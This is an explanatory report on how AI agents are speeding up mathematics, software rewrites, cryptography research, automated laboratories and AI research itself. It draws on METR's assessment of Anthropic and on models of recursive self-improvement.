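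Some forecasts have been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC now expects worldwide shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030. If the 2026 total is around 55,000, IDC's forecast implies that shipments will double about once a year. Doubling every five months would bring them to around 40 million in 2030.

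Supply and demand both give good reasons to expect a number closer to IDC's figure. Suppliers can probably provide motors, gears and batteries for 50,000 robots without much new capacity, but tens of millions would require new factories and perhaps new mines. Demand could also fall short, since about 69% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, where few of them replace a worker.

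Price looks like a smaller obstacle. A year ago, the average humanoid robot cost about $37,000, and it now costs just under $30,000. If a $30,000 robot worked 4,000 hours a year for three years, it would cost $2.50 an hour, plus electricity, repairs and the wages of whoever steps in when it fails.

In principle, robots that build robots could make production grow much faster. If making a robot and all its parts took 1,000 hours of work, and a robot could do 5,000 hours of that work a year, each robot would build five more in a year and their number would double about every seven weeks. These figures are only an illustration, but materials, machine tools and factory space would soon limit growth. Today's robots are also far from doing all the work. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that manufacturers have put humanoids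 on trial factory lines. Assembling a robot takes precise work with small parts, and on RoboDojo's precision tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 19% of its attempts.

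## What agents do in science and engineering, and what still slows them

Suppose a team wants a cheaper catalyst for fuel cells. It has to choose that problem over others, guess which metals might work, design a test, run it, check that the result is real, and get a manufacturer to use the catalyst. Agents are good at some of these six stages and hardly involved in others, so whole projects have sped up much less than the stages where agents help most.

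### How far agents get at each stage

People still choose most of the research questions, which takes the kind of judgment that METR found models bad at. But Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which AI research ideas will work.

Coming up with hypotheses is much easier for agents. Google's AI Co-scientist handles the steps from proposing hypotheses to designing experiments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. Models can also read existing work accurately enough to build on it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers reviewed hypotheses extracted from their own papers, and only 1.4% of the researchers called the extracts hallucinations.

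How well agents run and check a test depends on where it takes place. In AI research, where experiments are programs, one automated system came up with ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But Chan and colleagues note that even in this field, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A laboratory test also needs equipment, materials and often a person to do manual work.

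Agents do least in the last stage. A new drug needs trials and approval, and a new catalyst needs a factory.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can do most of the checking. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Rewriting a proof for Lean is the difficult part. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, while Lean needs every step and its libraries contain only a small part of that work. Mathematicians expected rewriting the proof of Fermat's theorem to take years, but in September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version that dozens of agents had written in 11 days.

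That version ran to 13 million lines, which nobody is going to read. What people must read is the statement of the theorem, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows with a false version of Fermat's theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \geq 3$$

This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove than it should be is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and the mistake stays hidden.

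Long definitions make such slips harder to find. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed the computer check, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

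The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released that month took more work to assess. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the main result has not been verified in Lean. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the corollary is impressive in itself.

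Proof checkers make AI proofs usable because people have to read only the statement and definitions, not the whole proof. They are also getting easier to use. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives instructions with which an agent can translate most self-contained papers of up to 150 pages into Lean.

### Rewriting large programs

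Software has no complete equivalent of Lean in everyday use, but an agent rewriting an existing program can come close by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and looking for differences. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

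GitHub, which hosts software projects, used AI to rebuild the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code, and the AI cost about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (the newsletter Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The engineer who did most of the work, with a team behind him, thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By his estimate, the project went roughly three to seven times faster. A new product would probably gain less, because someone has to decide what it should do and find out whether customers like it.

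### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of related systems.

Many lattice codes rest on a problem called learning with errors:

$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

Here $A$ is a public table of numbers, $s$ is the secret, $e$ is a list of small random errors, and $b$ is public. "Mod $q$" means that only remainders after division by $q$ count. Anyone could find $s$ with school algebra if there were no errors, but the errors turn the task into finding the nearest point of a grid (the lattice) in hundreds of dimensions, which no known method does quickly.

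An unstructured code fills $A$ with independent random numbers, which makes it large and slow. A structured code builds $A$ from blocks, and each block repeats a single list of $n$ numbers in shifted positions. With $n = 256$, a block needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536. The American standards ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, both save space this way. Cryptographers knew the pattern might help an attacker, but *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks did not use it.

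Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. When the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes about

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, where $O(\log n)$ means at most a constant times the logarithm of $n$. To get a feel for this, set the constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 then raises the number of steps from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. If the cost were $2^n$, it would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Longer blocks therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

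The real constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, used AI models to help estimate how many quantum operations the attack would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the total far above $2^{1000}$, a 302-digit number, for even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer steps and are still hopelessly slow. Stronger versions of the standards also add blocks while keeping $n$ at 256, so the attack's main advantage, which appears as $n$ grows, does not carry over directly.

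The same research also had good news for defenders. Claude found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The three supporting papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured codes. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured codes will withstand quantum computers. The proofs are stronger evidence than the failed search, which is only as convincing as the effort behind it, so the panel asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks, and how hard they worked on each.

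Experts drew somewhat different conclusions about the structured codes. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" cryptography are not really post-quantum, because the problems they rely on are no longer hard for a quantum computer in theory. CIRG recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, since quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. Both positions are reasonable, because Aaronson is describing how the problem scales and CIRG is advising people who have to protect data now. The panel expects the attack to improve, so it also recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining codes with different mathematical foundations.

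Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before it published the papers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the proofs come with Lean versions and that AI models compared the formal statements with the papers. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, according to *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Ryan expected standards bodies to need weeks or months to work out what the results mean for them.

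An earlier case shows more clearly how people and agents divide such work. In July, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that human experts had reviewed for more than two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent made it work. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly managed the project.

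Replacing weak cryptography takes far longer than finding the weakness. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found separate flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

### Laboratories that agents direct

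An automated laboratory connects a model that chooses experiments to machines that carry them out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one such project in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, published in February 2026. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a broth of cell contents, without living cells, and the project aimed to make the broth cheaper. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Ginkgo's robots mixed the broths and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. People improved the procedures and loaded the chemicals. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of a gram of protein had fallen 40%, from $698 to $422. The team tested only one protein, so the recipe may save less on others.

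Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a similar arrangement to search for fuel-cell catalysts. Their system, described by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*, chose recipes by combining information that language models drew from published papers with a statistical method for picking the most informative next test. Robots mixed the metals, heated them and measured their performance, while cameras checked for faults such as a misplaced sample. People set the goal and did most of the repairs. In three months the system ran 3,500 tests on more than 900 recipes, about 39 tests a day. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

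People had chosen the question in both projects, along with the list of possible ingredients. Both also had a result that a machine could measure quickly. A study of whether a drug prevents dementia has neither advantage, because the possible causes are open-ended and patients may take years to show a benefit. Automated laboratories will probably help most, then, where researchers already know what to measure and have too many combinations to try by hand. (Laboratory agents could also help someone make a weapon, though such a person would need suitable equipment.)

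### Why a project speeds up less than its parts

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same sum works for research. If a project takes one unit of time, and agents make a share $f$ of it $s$ times faster, that share now takes $f/s$ and the rest still takes $1-f$. So

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

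Suppose a biology project takes 40 weeks of reading, programming, analysis and writing, and 10 weeks of growing cells. If agents do the first part 20 times faster, it takes two weeks. The cells still take 10 weeks, so the whole project shrinks from 50 weeks to 12, which is only about 4.2 times faster.

| Share of the project sped up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
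| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Twice as fast an agent would cut the biology project from 12 weeks to 11. A way to grow the cells in half the time would cut it to seven. (Economists apply much the same reasoning to weak links in the whole economy.)

The main weakness of Amdahl's law here is that it assumes the project keeps the same steps. A team with cheap computing might replace some experiments with simulations, or use an agent's analysis to drop a doomed experiment early, and either change would also shrink the slow part. But simulations need good data, and the *AI Index Report* finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already have plenty of it, such as structural biology and materials science.

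### What scientists report

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) allows a rough test of this. The survey, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If their work would take 45 hours without AI, it now takes about 38, a speed-up of 1.18. By Amdahl's law, AI that made tasks 20 times faster would produce that speed-up if it were used for only about 16% of the work. If it made tasks twice as fast, the share would be about 31%.

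The scientists estimated those hours themselves, and people often misjudge how much time they save. The figure may also be a poor measure of the time agents save, because many researchers use simpler tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research by early 2026, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

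About 41% of the scientists in the Google survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. Amdahl's law is consistent with this, but it describes a single project, and a backlog builds up when a laboratory starts more projects than it can finish. Suppose a group can test four ideas a month, and agents raise the number it thinks of from four to ten. After a year, the group will have 72 untested ideas and will still be testing four a month.

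A longer list can still help the group pick better ideas to test, depending on how well agents or the scientists themselves can rank untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders. For now, a funder of a typical laboratory would probably get more from paying for faster testing than for another source of hypotheses.

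## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI research suits agents unusually well, because most of its experiments are programs. A company builds a language model mainly by pretraining it to predict text and then training it with reinforcement learning. Researchers look for better ways to do both. They choose an idea, write code to test it, run the test on some of the company's chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next large training run.

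According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the same essay, Anthropic rates Claude at least as good as skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but much worse at choosing goals, which fits the weakness in judgment that METR found.

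In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research its agents lead. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records and internal messages for July. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, with people supervising at a high level, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. Because Claude both studied and graded its own role, the 26% could be quite inaccurate, but the rise from under 1% is too large to be only a grading error.

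Research does not increase in proportion to the work agents do, because someone has to read and understand the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### What eight times as much code is worth

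The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research a person gets done when code output rises eightfold. In the simplest version of the calculation,

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $U$ is the researcher's speed-up, $M$ is the increase in code, and $\beta$ is the elasticity of research output to code (the percentage by which research output rises when code rises by 1%). If researchers used to spend half their time coding, $\beta$ is about 0.5, and $8^{0.5}$ is 2.8. This allows for no help with thinking, writing or meetings. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and the answer hardly moved.

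A bigger problem is that each line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In a 2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long for the same task, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times rather than 8, and the researcher's speed-up falls to roughly 2 times. Some of the code may also be for things nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

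A randomised trial would avoid most of this guesswork, but trials have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, though the developers believed they were about 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low.

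METR compared one model with another so that nobody had to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model extra training. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

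That is a large gain from one model to a later one, on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added. But the trial covered only one task with a number to optimise, the kind of task agents do best. It didn't include choosing the problem or waiting for a large training run.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR needed a company's internal data to find out how much faster the models themselves are improving. Its evaluators worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their findings. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no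 payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and gives a model a higher score for passing harder ones. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{points per year after October 2025}}{\text{points per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

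dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a recent trend of about 29 points a year from METR's graph, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit about equally well. One reason for this range is that the index has no natural unit. The distance between two scores depends on how hard the benchmarks between them are, which METR has to assume.

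The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is the better figure. Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

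Another possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump with its larger Mythos models and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support this explanation but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That seems a sensible reading of the graph, and it would still be a substantial acceleration.

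### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest factor. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One researcher explained that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they try far more of them. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

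The 80% figure is the hardest to check. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but must largely trust METR on why it changed and whether it will last. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

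Anthropic's reason for withholding details is fair, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help people do it. But withholding them also lets the company decide what the public can learn about a risk it is creating. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Giving the full version to a second evaluator or a government would help without revealing anything to competitors.

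### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous, also uses a doubling in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

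In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. METR calculated that one of the document's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

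By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

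Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than the models have.

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on how well the algorithms use it. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year, two in total. To reach four units while compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds of progress to begin with, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
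2. Better algorithms take labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times faster with the same computing power for experiments then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the labour speed-up is perhaps tenfold.

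Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would not have the same effect, because the colleagues would get in one another's way.

The first two steps fit in one formula. If overall progress runs at $m$ times its old pace, AI caused a share $\varphi$ of the increase, algorithms used to supply a share $s$ of progress, and $\lambda$ is the elasticity of algorithmic progress to labour, the labour speed-up is

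$$\left(1 + \frac{\varphi(m-1)}{s}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The table shows how much the answer changes with the inputs, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace ($m$) | Share due to AI ($\varphi$) | Algorithms' old share ($s$) | Elasticity to labour ($\lambda$) | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
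| 1.9 | 80% | 67% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 50% | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 20 |

METR's central figures give about 6 rather than 9, and its figure for all developers gives less than 3. The elasticity matters just as much, and 0.5 is a simplifying assumption. The direction of the argument is sound, because researchers are only one input to progress, but as Cotra says, the size of the multiplier is very uncertain.

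Kwa's estimates look more modest, partly because they measure something different. With an elasticity of 0.55, Kwa finds that doubling research output takes about 3.5 times the labour. This calculation omits Cotra's first step, in which research has to improve by more than a factor of two because training compute keeps growing at its old rate. At the same elasticity, tripling research output would take about 7.4 times the labour.

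Cotra also assumes that points on the index reflect steady gains in algorithms and compute, but a single discovery sometimes raises scores a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If Anthropic found something similar in late 2025, its scores could have risen quickly for a year without a tenfold increase in labour.

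In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a figure close to Cotra's. The polls counted emoji reactions on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. People can be much faster at tasks they would otherwise never have done, but such tasks add less to research than the time saved suggests. A labour speed-up of three to ten times seems easier to defend than one of ten or twelve. Whether the speed-up will compound, as Cotra fears, depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

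### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

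OpenAI measured the loss (prediction error) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That does not mean AI made OpenAI's research seven times faster, because the old pace was exceptionally slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made most of its progress through reinforcement learning. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, ordinary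 human work could explain most of the drop. A few more models should test this strong objection, since a one-time catch-up could not explain continued progress at the new pace.

A change in loss may also mean less for finished models than it appears to. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, but noted that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. The capability indexes show no break in trend to match OpenAI's. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a model taking a test can reason at length before it answers.

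### Google DeepMind, and how the findings could all be true

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

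An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the two are compatible. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that without AI the same researchers would make 20% less progress this year than last. If AI makes them 25% more productive, they make as much progress as last year, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, but the trend line would still be straight. The interview also came some weeks after the report, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind.

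Running Cotra's reasoning backwards explains more of the difference between the companies. If algorithms supply half of progress and the elasticity to labour is 0.5, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast improve algorithms 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress rises by only 29%. An increase of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models, especially if new ideas are getting harder to find, which would cancel part of it. If researchers work six times as fast, overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, and the increase begins to be noticeable. Google's researchers could therefore be getting substantial help from AI without a visible change in the index, while Anthropic, which may use agents more heavily, has passed the point where a change becomes visible.

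Part of the gap could also come from different starting points. METR concedes that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would exaggerate the speed-up, and Google may not have had such a period. Anthropic's index, Google's index and OpenAI's losses also come from private measurements on different tests, and no outsider has analyzed all three companies' models in the same way and with the same access. Until someone does, Anthropic's doubling is good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry.

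## Whether faster AI research would keep getting faster

Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they used to, but this doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. AI could speed up research only once, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner. In the second case, called self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress would keep getting faster without any growth in human staff or computing power. If the acceleration were strong enough, it would become an intelligence explosion, with years of AI progress happening in months or less. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find.

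### Diminishing returns to research

The usual starting point is a model that Charles Jones devised for whole economies in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power. It has grown a lot. Matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, took about 700 times less training by 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. $L$ is research labour, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress. $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

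$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, the second takes 9 and the third 18. Nine doublings would take about 190 years in total.

Companies kept hiring, so AI has not slowed like this. Total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But easy gains do run out. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions two that researchers could find only once: deleting duplicated text from the data, and choosing the right balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

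### What full automation would change

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Or it can train better ones, which the model treats as worth twice as many, although nobody knows whether they would be. Labour then grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to

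$$A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, exceed 1, and fades if they are below 1. The table shows one case of each. The first uses Chan and colleagues' averages of published estimates ($\lambda = 1.40$, $\beta = 1.01$), and the second uses illustrative values ($\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1$).

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 |
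|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, the pace is more than ten times the starting pace, and progress that would take a year today takes about five weeks. From this, Chan and colleagues estimate that research would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slows it.

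In the second case, the pace has halved by the sixth doubling, but algorithms still become 512 times as efficient in a little over six years. A fixed human staff would take 190 years to make the same gain. Algorithms can therefore still improve a great deal when $r$ is below 1, even though the acceleration can't sustain itself.

The estimate of a year and a half is less certain than the threshold. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe because researchers get in one another's way. The historical data constrain the ratio $r$ better than they constrain either exponent. With the same $r$, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months if $\lambda$ is 1 and 32 months if it is 0.7.

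### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research labour have both grown steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if a field's algorithms become four times as efficient while its number of researchers doubles, $r$ is 2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates are about 1.2 for reinforcement learning, 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). An older estimate for computer chess, which has much better records of progress, is 0.83.

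Counting a field's papers is a poor way to measure the labour behind its progress, because fields borrow from each other. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Counting outside researchers would probably raise $r$, since their numbers have grown more slowly. A more serious problem is that computing power also grew very fast in those years, and some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. If some of the progress came from more computing power, $r$ is lower than it looks.

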